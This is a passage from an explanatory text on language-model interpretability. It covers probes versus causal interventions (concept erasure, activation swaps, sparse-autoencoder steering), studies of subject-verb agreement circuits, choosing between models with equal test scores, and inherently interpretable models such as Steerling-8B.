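Most of these experiments used models far smaller than current ones, but that matters little for their main negative conclusion. The rule that a model needs every property a probe can read is false if it fails in even one ordinary network, and anyone who wants to apply it to a larger model has to explain why it should hold there. The artificial task with the letter "c" suggests that models with more capacity keep more unneeded information, but it compared LSTMs with 10 to 600 units, so it is weak evidence about models with billions of parameters.

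The numerical results are much harder to generalize. The shares of 50% and 5% come from one small network with two features, and even the direction of the bias differs in some image networks. Lovering and colleagues' correlations come from tasks with one target and one shortcut, whereas a real dataset may contain many of each.

It is also hard to say what a large language model doesn't need. Ravichander and colleagues could hold tense constant because their models had a single narrow task, but almost any linguistic property is useful somewhere to a model trained to predict all kinds of text. A property that has no effect on one prediction may still matter for another. At "keys" in "The keys to the cabinet are", for instance, the fact that the noun is plural does little to help predict "to", but the model needs this information three words later to predict "are". *Understanding the Emergence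 of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) calls such features "pre-cached" and estimates how much they contribute in Google's Gemma 2.

Fine-tuning a pretrained transformer for a narrow task gives the experimenter back some control. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) compares copies of ModernBERT that were trained to recognise authors using different methods of scoring texts. One copy performed about four times as well as another, but linear probes recovered stylistic features such as word length and punctuation equally well from both, at the same layers. The paper concludes that the copies more plausibly differ in how they use these features than in what they encode. The better copy could still encode something that the probes did not cover.

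## Changing internal information to see whether the model uses it

To test whether a trained model uses information in its representations, researchers change that information while the model processes a text. A probe's success can't show this, because a probe detects information without changing it. If Pythia-70m gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet" because its representations encode the subject as plural, then erasing that information or changing it to singular should make "is" more probable.

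### Erasing a property

Iterative nullspace projection, which Rocchetti and Ferrara describe step by step, starts from an ordinary linear probe. The researcher trains a probe to predict the subject's number from the vector h at "cabinet", takes the probe's weights w, and removes the part of h that lies along w:

h′ = h − [(w · h) / (w · w)] w

Suppose the vector has only two numbers, h = (2, 1), and w = (3, 4). Then w · h = 10 and w · w = 25, so h′ = (2, 1) − (10/25) × (3, 4) = (0.8, −0.6), and w · h′ = 0. The same calculation gives 0 for every other phrase, so the probe gives all of them the same answer.

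A new probe may still find grammatical number along another direction, so the researcher trains one on the altered vectors, removes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than guessing. The model then continues from the altered vectors. If its preference for "are" largely disappears, it was probably using the erased information.

LEACE, which Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs only one step. It relies on the fact that no linear probe can beat a constant guess if the average vector is the same for every label. Let δ be the average vector for plural subjects minus the average for singular ones, μ the overall average, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the vectors vary together. If Σ has an inverse, LEACE computes

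h′ = h − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ

The fraction in brackets measures how far h lies towards the plural side. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, the fraction averages ½ for plural subjects and −½ for singular ones, so the subtraction moves the average vector of each group to μ. Among linear edits that achieve this, LEACE changes the vectors least, measured by average squared distance. Either method may leave behind information that only a more complex probe could read.

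### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Elazar and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection to erase BERT's information about parts of speech, types of dependency link, types of named entity (such as person or place), and phrase boundaries. After each erasure, they measured how much BERT's word predictions changed.

They compared each erasure with a control that removed the same number of random directions. Erasing a property with many labels takes more directions than erasing one with two, and removing many directions can harm predictions whatever information they contain. An erasure is therefore evidence that BERT uses a property only if it harms predictions more than the random removal does.

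Probe accuracy was a poor guide to the effect of erasure. For example, probes could detect phrase boundaries, but erasing this information hardly affected BERT's predictions, while erasing part-of-speech information harmed them considerably. Elazar and colleagues concluded that researchers should not infer what a model uses from how well a probe performs. Ravichander and colleagues' results support the same conclusion, because their models encoded properties that their task did not need.

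### Swapping states between two sentences

Swapping vectors between sentences lets a researcher predict which word the model will choose, whereas erasing information lets them predict only that it will do worse. For example, the researcher runs the model on "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet" and saves the vectors. They then run the plural sentence again, replacing the vector at one token and layer with the corresponding vector from the singular sentence. If the replaced vector carried the subject's number, the model should now favour "is" over "are".

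The effect of a swap depends on the token and the layer. Before the first layer, the vector for "cabinet" is the same in both sentences, so swapping it changes nothing. After the last layer, that vector determines the prediction, so swapping it reproduces the singular sentence's output exactly. The layer at which swaps start to change the prediction therefore shows roughly when the number information reaches "cabinet". At "keys", a swap before the first layer is equivalent to changing the word, but a swap after attention has copied the number elsewhere has little effect.

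Researchers can also combine the two methods. In an example from Rocchetti and Ferrara, a model has to fill the gap in "The cat that chased the dog ___ sleeping". The researcher uses iterative nullspace projection to find the number information in the vector for "cat", then shifts the vector to the plural side instead of deleting that information. If the prediction changes from "is" to "are", the model was using the number information to choose the verb.

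A whole vector carries much more than grammatical number, so a successful swap may leave it unclear which information made the difference. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, addressed this problem by comparing replacement vectors from several sources. They studied texts that a model translated well in one language direction and badly in another. They replaced the vector at the last token of the failing prompt with one from the successful prompt for the same text, one from a different text, or the average over all successful prompts.

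In Gemma 3 4B, swapping in vectors from a successful translation into English at layer 16 made the model write English. The vectors worked about equally well whichever text they came from, so they must have supplied the choice of language and not the content of the text. From layer 17, the vector from the same text did better than the others. The same change occurred with four-option reading-comprehension questions. With vectors from the same question, accuracy was 22% for swaps at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while vectors from other questions left it near the 25% expected from guessing.

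### Turning one direction down or up

A sparse autoencoder makes narrower edits possible, because it rewrites a vector as a sum of directions, each with a strength. If direction d has strength f, switching it off means subtracting its contribution, and amplifying it (often called steering) means adding more of it:

switched off: h′ = h − f d

amplified: h′ = h + α d

For example, if the plural direction has strength 2 at "keys", switching it off subtracts 2d from that token's vector.

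The formula for the verb preference gives the effect of editing the final vector at "cabinet". Switching off d lowers log p(are) − log p(is) by f d · (u_are − u_is), ignoring any rescaling before the last step. The researcher has to run the remaining layers to find the effect of an edit in an earlier layer.

Solinsky and Pakhomov combined this kind of edit with swapping. They took two sentences that differ only in the subject's number and set one direction in the first sentence to the strength it had in the second. Their measure of the effect is

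strength = (B_edited − B_original) / (B_other − B_original)

B is the model's preference for singular verbs over plural ones, and B_other is its value for the other sentence. Suppose B is −2 after "The keys to the cabinet" and 2 after "The key to the cabinet", a difference of 4. If the edit raises B from −2 to −0.4, a change of 1.6, its strength is 1.6/4 = 0.4. B combines 367 pairs of verb forms because a direction that affects only "has" and "have" might relate to tense rather than number.

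### How three models carry the plural

Solinsky and Pakhomov compared Pythia-70m with Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b. For each model, the table gives the strengths for the most influential direction in the lookup table that turns tokens into vectors:

| Model and sentence type | Lowering the direction on a plural subject | Raising it on a singular subject |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m, "The men in the park" | 0.63 | 0.26 |
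| Gemma-2-2b, "The men in the park" | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8b, "The men in the park" | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Pythia-70m, "The men that the dog bites" | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-2-2b, "The men that the dog bites" | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8b, "The men that the dog bites" | 0.46 | 0.69 |

Nearly all the influential directions in the three lookup tables marked plural nouns, and only one, in Llama, marked singular nouns. Solinsky and Pakhomov infer that the models treat singular as the default and mark only the plural. The rest of Pythia's computation fits this account, since it favours singular verbs until a plural subject suppresses that preference. Llama fits less well because, although it also has few singular directions, raising its main plural direction had a larger effect than lowering it.

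In Pythia, the strengths of the eight directions found for sentences like "The men in the park" add up to 3.53 when the directions are lowered one at a time, so these strengths are not shares of a total. Solinsky and Pakhomov note that many autoencoder directions overlap, and suspect that several of theirs should have been one direction.

They also traced how the information reaches the verb in Pythia, and found three routes:

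- **No transfer between tokens.** In "The man that the dogs", the next verb has to agree with "dogs". The number is already at the last token, so the model doesn't need attention to fetch it.
- **One transfer.** Attention copies number from the subject directly to the last token.
- **Two transfers.** Attention first copies number to the word after the subject, such as "to" in "The keys to the cabinet", and then from there to the last token. A plural subject weakens a singular mark on the middle word, which had been holding back a plural-verb direction at the end.

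The route with two transfers helps explain some mistakes. In "The boys that the mother", the next verb should agree with "mother", but Pythia copies the plural number of "boys" to every word of the clause. Solinsky and Pakhomov removed the resulting plural-verb direction at the last token, and the model's preference for singular verbs rose, which shows that this direction is a cause of the error.

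### Agreement through about 200 neurons

In these experiments, the autoencoder determined which pieces of the representation the researchers could change. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B without an autoencoder. It used neurons, the individual numbers computed by the part of a layer that processes each token separately.

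For each of four sentence types, they ranked the neurons with an attribution method on 300 pairs of sentences, selected the highest-ranked ones, and tested them on 40 further pairs. They tested the selected set in two ways. Let m be the average difference between the scores of the correct and incorrect verb forms:

faithfulness = [m(only the set active) − m(no neurons active)] / [m(full model) − m(no neurons active)]

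completeness = [m(all but the set active) − m(no neurons active)] / [m(full model) − m(no neurons active)]

An inactive neuron keeps its average value instead of responding to the sentence. A perfect set has a faithfulness of 1, because it can do the task without the other neurons, and a completeness of 0, because the other neurons can't do the task without it. (Faithfulness here describes the selected set, not an explanation of one output.)

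About 200 neurons came close to both ideals, out of several hundred thousand at each token. The attention heads kept working throughout, so they may have helped carry the number from "keys" to "cabinet". The sentences came from simple templates, so agreement in ordinary text may need more neurons.

This study used attribution to identify neurons that might matter and intervention to test whether they did. Solinsky and Pakhomov's results show why the test is needed. In one type of sentence, a gradient-based search that takes little compute found only one of three plural directions, although full-sized edits showed that the other two also had strong effects.

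### Are single directions necessary?

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested directions that respond to a single word and its variants. If the model uses these directions, switching off the one for "cabinet" should lower the model's score for "cabinet". The researchers ran the test at nearly every layer for seven combinations of model and autoencoder, and compared each direction with a random one that was about as strong when active.

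In 178 of 208 layers, switching off a direction tied to a single word lowered that word's score significantly more than switching off a random direction, after correcting for the number of tests. Switching off directions in late layers affected the output most, while doing so in early layers disrupted the layers that followed more.

Deleting a direction for a content noun lowered the noun's score by 0.063 on average, which cuts its odds by about 6% relative to a word whose score is unchanged. The average fall was 0.220 for function words, such as "the", and 0.522 for numbers and digits. The directions contribute to the output, but "necessary" is a strong term for them because the model can usually still produce the word without them.

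Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, measured larger effects than Cho and colleagues did, using Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They chose directions whose weights pointed to a coherent group of words, such as "frozen" and "ice". Across 16 sets of tests, switching off one of these directions changed the score of its main word by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for control directions of matched size. The chosen direction had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs. Much of the difference between the two studies is probably because Liu and Deng tested each direction on the text that activated it most strongly, whereas Cho and colleagues averaged over all the places where a direction was active.

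### Can attributions predict the effect of steering?

Testing thousands of directions by intervention is slow, so it would be useful if attributions could predict the results. Xie and Al-Moubayed tested whether they could, using GPT-2 Small and sentences from film reviews. They trained a linear classifier to predict sentiment from the strengths of autoencoder directions at layer 7, and scored each direction's contribution with SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. They then amplified 116 directions one at a time and compared the SHAP scores with the changes in GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful". They repeated the comparison with a small neural network as the classifier.

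| Scores | Correlation with the size of the effect | Correlation with its direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear classifier | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Weights of the linear classifier | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| SHAP, small neural network | 0.279 | −0.157 |

For both the linear classifier and the small neural network, SHAP helped somewhat to predict which directions would have a large effect, but not whether amplifying them would favour "wonderful" or "awful". The linear classifier's weights helped somewhat to predict which word would be favoured, but not the size of the effect. The correlations of 0.256, 0.279 and 0.410 were statistically significant, and the other three were not.

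SHAP's failure on direction has a partial explanation in how Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged the scores. For a linear classifier, a direction's average SHAP score is

weight × (average strength in the test sentences − average strength in the background sentences)

Both sets of sentences come from the same collection of reviews, so a direction's average strength should be similar in both, and chance can determine which average is larger. Suppose a direction has a weight of 2 and average strengths of 0.48 and 0.50 in the two sets. Its average SHAP score is 2 × (0.48 − 0.50) = −0.04, although amplifying the direction makes the classifier more positive, as the sign of its weight correctly indicates.

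Scores for individual sentences avoid some of this problem. Among directions active in a sentence, the sentence's own SHAP scores had a correlation of 0.144 with the sign of the effect of switching those directions off, compared with −0.311 for the averaged scores. This correlation is still weak, and all the results come from one small model, one layer and one task. When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the steering test on random samples of 20 directions, no correlation remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

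### What encoding and use have to do with each other

Xie and Al-Moubayed's SHAP scores explain the classifier used to probe GPT-2, while steering changes GPT-2 itself. A score can correctly describe how the classifier uses a direction and still be wrong about GPT-2, because the two may combine the same information differently.

The correlation of 0.410 nevertheless suggests that encoding and use are related. The classifier's weights show whether a direction is associated with positive or negative reviews, which helped predict which way GPT-2's preference would move, but not how far. Knowing what a direction encodes may suggest what kind of effect to look for, but researchers still have to intervene to find out whether the effect is large enough to matter.

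Qian and Scherrer found that autoencoder directions people can match to a language can have little effect on the language a model writes in. In Gemma 3 4B, swapping the whole vector or using an average at the layer where the switch began put 76% to 97% of outputs into English. Editing three to seven autoencoder directions that they had matched to the languages by hand left the figure at 0% to 5%, the same as with no edit.

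The pattern was the opposite for closely related languages, such as Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish. At layers 24 and 25, 50 autoencoder directions accounted for 91% to 95% of the average difference between the vectors for the two languages. But swapping the whole vector at the last token changed the output language in only 6% to 7% of cases, compared with 0% to 3% without a swap. This vector, by itself, had little influence on which language the model chose.

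### When an edit damages other information

Erasing one property can remove others. In the two-number example, erasing the direction (3, 4) also changed the first number from 2 to 0.8. This would affect any later calculation that uses the first number, even one unrelated to grammatical number.

The problem is worse when properties are correlated. Suppose a lender uses LEACE to erase applicants' sex from a model's representations, and the loan scores change. If the women and men in the data tend to have different jobs, the average difference between their vectors includes information about jobs. LEACE removes the job information along that direction too, so the changed scores would not prove that the model had used sex.

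Random directions help rule out general damage, but not damage to information about jobs, because they have no particular connection with jobs. A better solution is to estimate the direction from data in which jobs are balanced between women and men, or to swap states between two applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. Researchers can also train probes to check that other properties are still readable after the edit.

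Qian and Scherrer show that which information is removed can matter more than how much. They removed the autoencoder directions specific to one text from the vector they were transferring. This improved the translation at layer 16 by 4.6 points on a measure of overlap with a reference translation, but made it worse from layer 17 onward. A random control, which removed an equal amount along other active directions, did more harm at every layer tested.

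### Unnatural states

An edited model may behave strangely because the edit gives it a vector unlike any it normally computes. Deleting words from a sentence raises the same objection. Setting a neuron to zero may be a drastic change if its usual value is 5, so Arora and colleagues preferred average values in their main tests. Swapping in values from real sentences can still produce an unusual combination, such as a singular value among otherwise plural ones.

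Solinsky and Pakhomov found a clear example of a misleading effect. Adding one direction at the last token of phrases like "The men that the dog bites" made Pythia strongly favour plural verbs, which suggested that the direction was the mechanism for agreement with "men". But in unedited sentences, the direction's strength varied with the number of the other noun, "dog". The model could respond to the direction without using it for agreement with "men".

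They therefore added the requirement that a direction's strength in ordinary sentences differ clearly between cases where the supposed mechanism should be active and cases where it should not. Researchers can also keep edits within the usual range, as Xie and Al-Moubayed did by scaling each edit to the direction's typical strength. These precautions can't guarantee that the edited state is natural, but they make it less likely that an effect comes only from an extreme value.

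### Compensation by the rest of the model

An edit may also have no effect because the model has the same information elsewhere. If a researcher erases grammatical number from "cabinet" at layer 2, an attention head at layer 4 can copy it from "keys" again. The prediction may then stay the same even though the model normally uses the erased copy.

Cho and colleagues looked for spare information of this kind within a single vector. After switching off a direction, they applied the model's final step to the edited vector and checked whether the word's rank among all possible words was still no more than twice its original rank. It was for 96% to 98% of directions from LlamaScope, a set of autoencoders for Llama models. The figure was 62% to 71% for GemmaScope, a similar set for Gemma models, on the two Gemma-2 models.

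The difference could come from the models or from the autoencoders. On Gemma-3-1B, two kinds of autoencoder gave figures of 91% and 68%, so the choice of autoencoder matters. A high figure can also mean that the direction contributed little in the first place, and the effects of GemmaScope directions were much smaller in Gemma-3-1B than in Gemma-2-2B.

Compensation makes a null result hard to interpret, but if the verb changes after a well-controlled edit, the edited information had an effect despite any backup. To make null results more informative, researchers can remove several possible carriers together, as Arora and colleagues did when they tested whether the remaining neurons could still produce agreement. For "The keys to the cabinet", this might mean erasing number at "keys", "to" and "cabinet" in every layer. But erasing more increases the risk of damaging other information.

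## Choosing between models with similar scores

Interventions on internal states take time and require access to the model's vectors, so people choosing a model usually start with its accuracy on a standard test. Several candidates often have almost the same accuracy, but they may still behave very differently on kinds of sentences that are rare in the test.

### A hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier added to it. The resulting models all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out MNLI examples. The best model answered only about 118 more of the 9,815 examples correctly than the worst.

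They then tested the copies on HANS. These are the results for pairs in which the first sentence contains every word of the second but does not imply it:

| Type of pair | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped ("The doctor visited the lawyer", "The lawyer visited the doctor") | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Preposition ("The tourist by the manager saw the artists", "The artists saw the manager") | 4% | 41% | 76% |
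| Relative clause ("The actors saw the author who the judge advised", "The author saw the judge") | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Conjunction ("The doctors saw the athlete and the judge", "The athlete saw the judge") | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive ("The student was stopped by the doctor", "The student stopped the doctor") | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| All five types | 5% | 28% | 55% |

Guessing would give 50%, so even the best copy was not good at this. Every copy scored at least 93% on pairs where word overlap gives the right answer, so the copies that did better were not simply more reluctant to answer "entailment".

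McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen had reported a score of 0% for BERT on swapped nouns, which is at the bottom of the range. A researcher who fine-tunes one copy of each of two kinds of model and compares them on HANS could therefore rank them in the wrong order by chance.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that many solutions fit the training data about equally well, and that small chance differences in training determine which one a copy reaches. They did not test this, but it is consistent with MNLI, where so few training pairs contradict the overlap rule that dropping it barely improves a copy's fit to the training data.

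Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, looked for the layers where the copies part ways. They took the ten best and ten worst copies on the overlap pairs and stitched them together two at a time. In a stitched model, the early layers come from one copy and the remaining layers from another:

output = later layers of copy 2 (early layers of copy 1 (text))

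If the two copies represent a text in the same way at the join, the stitched model should work about as well as either original. Brown and colleagues measured its accuracy on ordinary MNLI sentences. Joins in the first three quarters of the layers barely lowered accuracy, even between a good copy and a bad one. Later joins lowered it substantially if one copy was good and the other bad, but hardly at all if both came from the same group. BERT has 12 layers, so the two groups differ mainly in about the last three.

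They interpret this to mean that the early layers are useful for using either syntax or overlap, and that later layers determine which one a copy uses. The experiment shows where the groups' vectors stop being interchangeable, but not what the last layers do with them. It can also reveal, without new test sentences, that two copies with the same score work differently. But it can't show which copy is better, and Brown and colleagues first needed the HANS results to sort the copies into groups.

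### Probing before fine-tuning

A probe trained on the original BERT would have given the same result for all 100 copies, because they all started from that model. Probing before fine-tuning can only help people choose between different pretrained models. That would still be useful, because fine-tuning every candidate takes a lot of computation.

In *Sort by Structure*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank (2022) tested this for parsing, the task of producing a sentence's dependency tree. Their probe adds a second matrix to Hewitt and Manning's structural probe to predict the type of each word's link and which word is the root. The probe then points every link away from the predicted root, which produces a complete tree with directions and labels.

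They applied the probe to 46 combinations of model and language, covering nine languages. For each combination, they also fine-tuned a full parser and compared the two rankings, using a correlation that gives more weight to the top of the ranking. The result was 0.58 on a scale from −1 to 1, which they convert into a probability of choosing the better of two models:

(0.58 + 1) / 2 = 0.79

Choosing at random would succeed 50% of the time. The probe also needed far less computing, training about 190,000 parameters compared with 583 million for the parser built on the largest model. The probe's labels and directions added almost nothing to the prediction, since an unlabelled version had nearly the same correlation, 0.57.

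The 79% figure may overstate how useful the probe is for choosing a model. It appears to pool all 46 combinations, so it could partly reflect that some languages are harder to parse than others, which does not help someone choose a model for Finnish. The main comparison also leaves out simple rules, such as choosing the largest model or one trained only on the target language.

One model, RemBERT, caused many of the errors. The probe consistently ranked it low, yet after fine-tuning, RemBERT produced the best parser for four of the nine languages. Without RemBERT, the probability of choosing the better model rises to 89%. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues checked whether the probe had been too simple to find RemBERT's syntax. They trained a full parser on its representations without changing the model, and RemBERT still did worse than two other multilingual models in almost every language.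 The probe therefore seems to have measured RemBERT correctly. RemBERT's advantage appeared only when fine-tuning could change the whole model, which a probe on the unchanged model can't detect.

Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022), in *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*, tried to predict accuracy itself for six classification tasks. They probed 12 layers for seven properties, including tense, subject number and the depth of the syntax tree, which gave 84 scores per model. For each task, they then searched for the three scores that best predicted fine-tuned accuracy in a linear regression:

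predicted accuracy = b₀ + b₁s₁ + b₂s₂ + b₃s₃

Using the best three scores in the regression reduced the prediction error by 42% to 81%, depending on the task, compared with using three random numbers in their place. Probing took about two hours of computing, while fine-tuning on all six tasks took around 30.

This baseline is weak because Zhu and colleagues report the best combination of three scores for each task but did not run a similar search over their random numbers. There are 95,284 ways to choose three scores from 84, and some will fit 25 models well by luck. Also, only five of the 25 models were originals. The other 20 were copies of those five that the researchers had damaged by training them on scrambled text. Telling a damaged model from a healthy one is easier than ranking two healthy ones, which is closer to a real choice between models.

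Their results also varied by task. RTE, an inference task like MNLI, was the hardest to predict, and the 12 scores for subject number predicted it worse than random numbers did.

Evidence from more recent models is thin and less encouraging. In Agarwal and colleagues' 2025 study, structural probe scores did not predict how well a model recognised grammatical sentences. This suggests that a probe score is a poor general measure of grammatical ability, but it doesn't contradict *Sort by Structure*, because Agarwal and colleagues did not fine-tune the models. People who use a model only through a company's website or programming interface usually can't probe it.

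Probes can also describe how candidates differ without ranking them. Salle, Jalouzot and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?*, compared BERT, GPT-2 and Mamba, a model that does not use attention. They tried to predict the distance between two words' vectors from the properties on which the words differ:

distance² ≈ sum of the weights of the properties that differ

Part of speech mattered most throughout BERT and GPT-2. In Mamba it was dominant only in the first and last layers, while a word's position in the sentence became much more important from about layer 10. Salle and colleagues did not test whether such differences affect accuracy on any task, so their comparison gives no reason to prefer any of the three models.

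### Choosing from explanations

If attributions show which words drive a model's predictions, people might be able to use them to spot a model that relies on the wrong words. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, tested this with two classifiers that sort newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism. One was trained on the original messages, whose headers and authors' names happen to predict the topic. The other was trained on the messages with many of these words removed.

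| | Original messages | Cleaned messages |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on newsgroup test messages | 94.0% | 88.6% |
| Accuracy on new religious and atheist websites | 57.3% | 69.0% |

Test accuracy favored the classifier that did worse on websites. The researchers showed crowdworkers explanations from both classifiers side by side, with six words highlighted in each of six messages, and asked which would do better in the real world. Each version of the experiment had 100 participants. Most chose correctly, especially when they saw LIME's explanations of carefully selected messages.

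The selection method matters because nobody can read thousands of explanations. It gives each word an importance equal to the square root of its total LIME weight over all the messages, then picks messages whose explanations together cover as much importance as possible, counting each word only once. Suppose "host" has a total weight of 9, "Keith" 4 and "Bible" 1, so their importances are 3, 2 and 1. A message explained by "host" and "Keith" adds 5. After that, a message explained by "host" and "Bible" adds only 1, because "host" has already been counted.

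The experiment had no group that saw the messages without explanations. A simpler method that deletes influential words one by one also worked well. The bad classifier was also easy to recognise, because someone who knows a little about religion can see that an author's name is a poor reason to call a message atheist.

The researchers also simulated a choice between models with nearly equal scores. They added ten artificial words to product reviews. In the training and validation data, each word appeared in 10% of the reviews of one class and 20% of the other, but in the test data it appeared equally often in both. They then trained pairs of classifiers whose validation accuracies were within 0.1 points of each other and whose test accuracies were at least 5 points apart. A simulated user picked the better classifier more often with LIME's explanations than with the simpler method's. But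 this user recognised every artificial word as untrustworthy, and a real person may not know which words to distrust.

González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, argue that such experiments partly measure what people already believe. If a good model behaves as a person would and a bad one obviously doesn't, participants can choose correctly by picking the one that agrees with them. In their own experiment, people chose between BERT models that answer questions about a passage, with the most influential words highlighted. They could easily tell a sensible model from a plainly bad one, but found the choice much harder when both seemed sensible.

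In another experiment, 123 people had to predict a model's answer from the ten words with the highest attributions. One model answered questions normally. The researchers had trained the other to pick the first place in the passage where the question's last word occurs. Participants predicted the models' answers this often:

| | No highlights | Integrated gradients | Plain gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
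| Normal model | 45% | 84% | 79% |
| Last-word model | 16% | 58% | 69% |

Without highlights, people expected the last-word model to give the right answer, even after seeing many of its actual answers. Highlights helped them notice its odd rule, though they may also have given some answers away, because the highlighted words can include the answer. Integrated gradients worked better for the normal model and plain gradients for the odd one, so testing only good models would have led to choosing the wrong method for detecting bad ones.

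Later studies with better controls found smaller benefits. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) asked 796 people to choose the more accurate of two models that predict the price of holiday lets. Participants saw bar charts of how much features such as the number of bedrooms mattered, except for a placebo group, whose charts showed random numbers. The data had a dense version with 19 features and a sparse version with eight more.

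| Source of the bar charts | Correct choices, dense data | Correct choices, sparse data | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

People shown random charts scored above 50% on the sparse data. Dinu and colleagues think that people with no other useful information chose the model with the smaller error on the example shown. This strategy would have been right in six of the ten sparse examples and five of the ten dense ones, which closely matches the results. SHAP's score on sparse data should therefore be compared with 60%, not 50%, which makes its advantage about 9 points. Its advantage on dense data is about 3 points.

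Ridge and lasso are simple linear models, so their charts showed the weights the model uses. On sparse data, people who saw the ridge charts chose worse than people who saw random charts. They may have trusted charts that looked informative and ignored the error, when relying on the error would have led to better choices. The experiment can't confirm that explanation, but it shows that a correct display of a simple model can still lead people to a worse choice. The participants were novices and the data was a table of numbers, so the effects may be larger or smaller for text.

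Even people familiar with machine learning may not choose models better with the help of explanations. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (2023) found no evidence that saliency maps, which highlight the most influential parts of an input, helped such people select a model. The sample was too small to rule out a small benefit, and the study covered mislabelled training data rather than spurious correlations, where explanations might help more.

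The LIME paper's test with an image classifier is closer to the problem of shortcuts. The researchers deliberately trained the classifier to call any animal in snow a wolf. Of 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course, 10 trusted it before seeing explanations and 3 did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cause rose from 12 to 25. The study had no control group that looked at the same pictures twice without explanations, but that increase would be large for a second look alone.

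Across these studies, explanations helped most when the model's bad reason was visible as a word or an object and people could recognise it as bad. Reliance on word overlap meets neither condition, because a highlight on "doctor" doesn't show whether the model only counted shared words.

### Models built to be readable

Rudin responds to these difficulties by recommending interpretable models, at least for important decisions, because a separate explanation of an opaque model is bound to be wrong somewhere. The 100 copies of BERT provide a further, practical reason, because if models with the same accuracy can work in different ways, a developer may be able to require an interpretable one without losing accuracy. Brown and colleagues cite Rudin for the claim that models designed to be interpretable often do about as well as others.

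For language models, the largest test of this idea so far is Steerling-8B, which its developer, Guide Labs, describes in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). It has 8 billion parameters and generates text by filling in masked tokens a block at a time. Between its last layer and its predictions, it splits the vector h into three parts:

h = k + q + e

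The first part, k, is a sum of directions for named concepts, such as "Mediterranean cuisine" or "formal tone", each multiplied by its strength in the text. The second, q, is a similar sum for unnamed concepts that the model discovers by itself, and e is whatever remains. Since the final step is linear, the score for a word such as "are" splits in the same way:

score(are) = k · u_are + q · u_are + e · u_are

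Guide Labs built a library of more than 33,000 named concepts and automatically labelled over a trillion tokens of training text to teach them to the model. It trained the model to predict these labels as well as words, keep the remainder small, and avoid putting the same information into the named and unnamed parts. In a pilot study, people rated how well each concept's name fitted the words associated with it. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names suggested by other people.

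Madsen and colleagues define an attribution as faithful if it meets two conditions. First, it must predict the effect of a specified kind of intervention to within a stated tolerance ξ:

|actual change in score − predicted change| ≤ ξ

Second, training must have prepared the model for the altered inputs or states the intervention produces. Steerling-8B learned from masked text, so masking a word to see whether it mattered addresses the main objection to deletion tests, which is that they give the model unfamiliar inputs. The definition also makes claims of faithfulness checkable, because it requires people to say which interventions they mean and how much error they allow.

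The effect of removing a named concept can be predicted exactly. If "formal tone" contributes 1.2 to a word's score, removing only that contribution lowers the score by 1.2. This follows from the algebra and would hold for any way of splitting h, even a meaningless one, as long as e contained the rest. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this, so they also require that the names be accurate and that the concepts account for enough of the prediction.

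Their measure of how much of a score the concepts explain counts both named and unnamed concepts. Suppose the named concepts add 3 to a score, the unnamed ones add 5 and the remainder adds 0.5. The concepts then account for 8 / 8.5 = 94% of the score, but a person can interpret only the 3 / 8.5 = 35% that comes from named concepts. A name can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. In a lender's model, a "steady employment" concept could similarly carry information about sex, and an exact attribution to it would look harmless.

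Most of Steerling-8B is also still opaque. It shows which concepts contributed to a word, but not how its earlier layers arrived at those concepts. Madsen and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the whole model is understandable. The model is therefore much less readable than a program that adds 2 points for "wonderful", but more readable than Pythia.

Steerling-8B's developers report that it comes within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models that used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing in training. This comparison can't separate any accuracy lost to readability from the effect of less training. Their series of smaller models, trained with and without the concept layer, is a better test. The layer reduced performance by a small amount that stayed the same as they increased the computing about a thousandfold. These are the developers' own results,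 so independent tests would be valuable. Madsen and colleagues expect weaker guarantees when the readability requirements apply only in fine-tuning, which matters to anyone who plans to fine-tune the model.

### Two classifiers with equal accuracy

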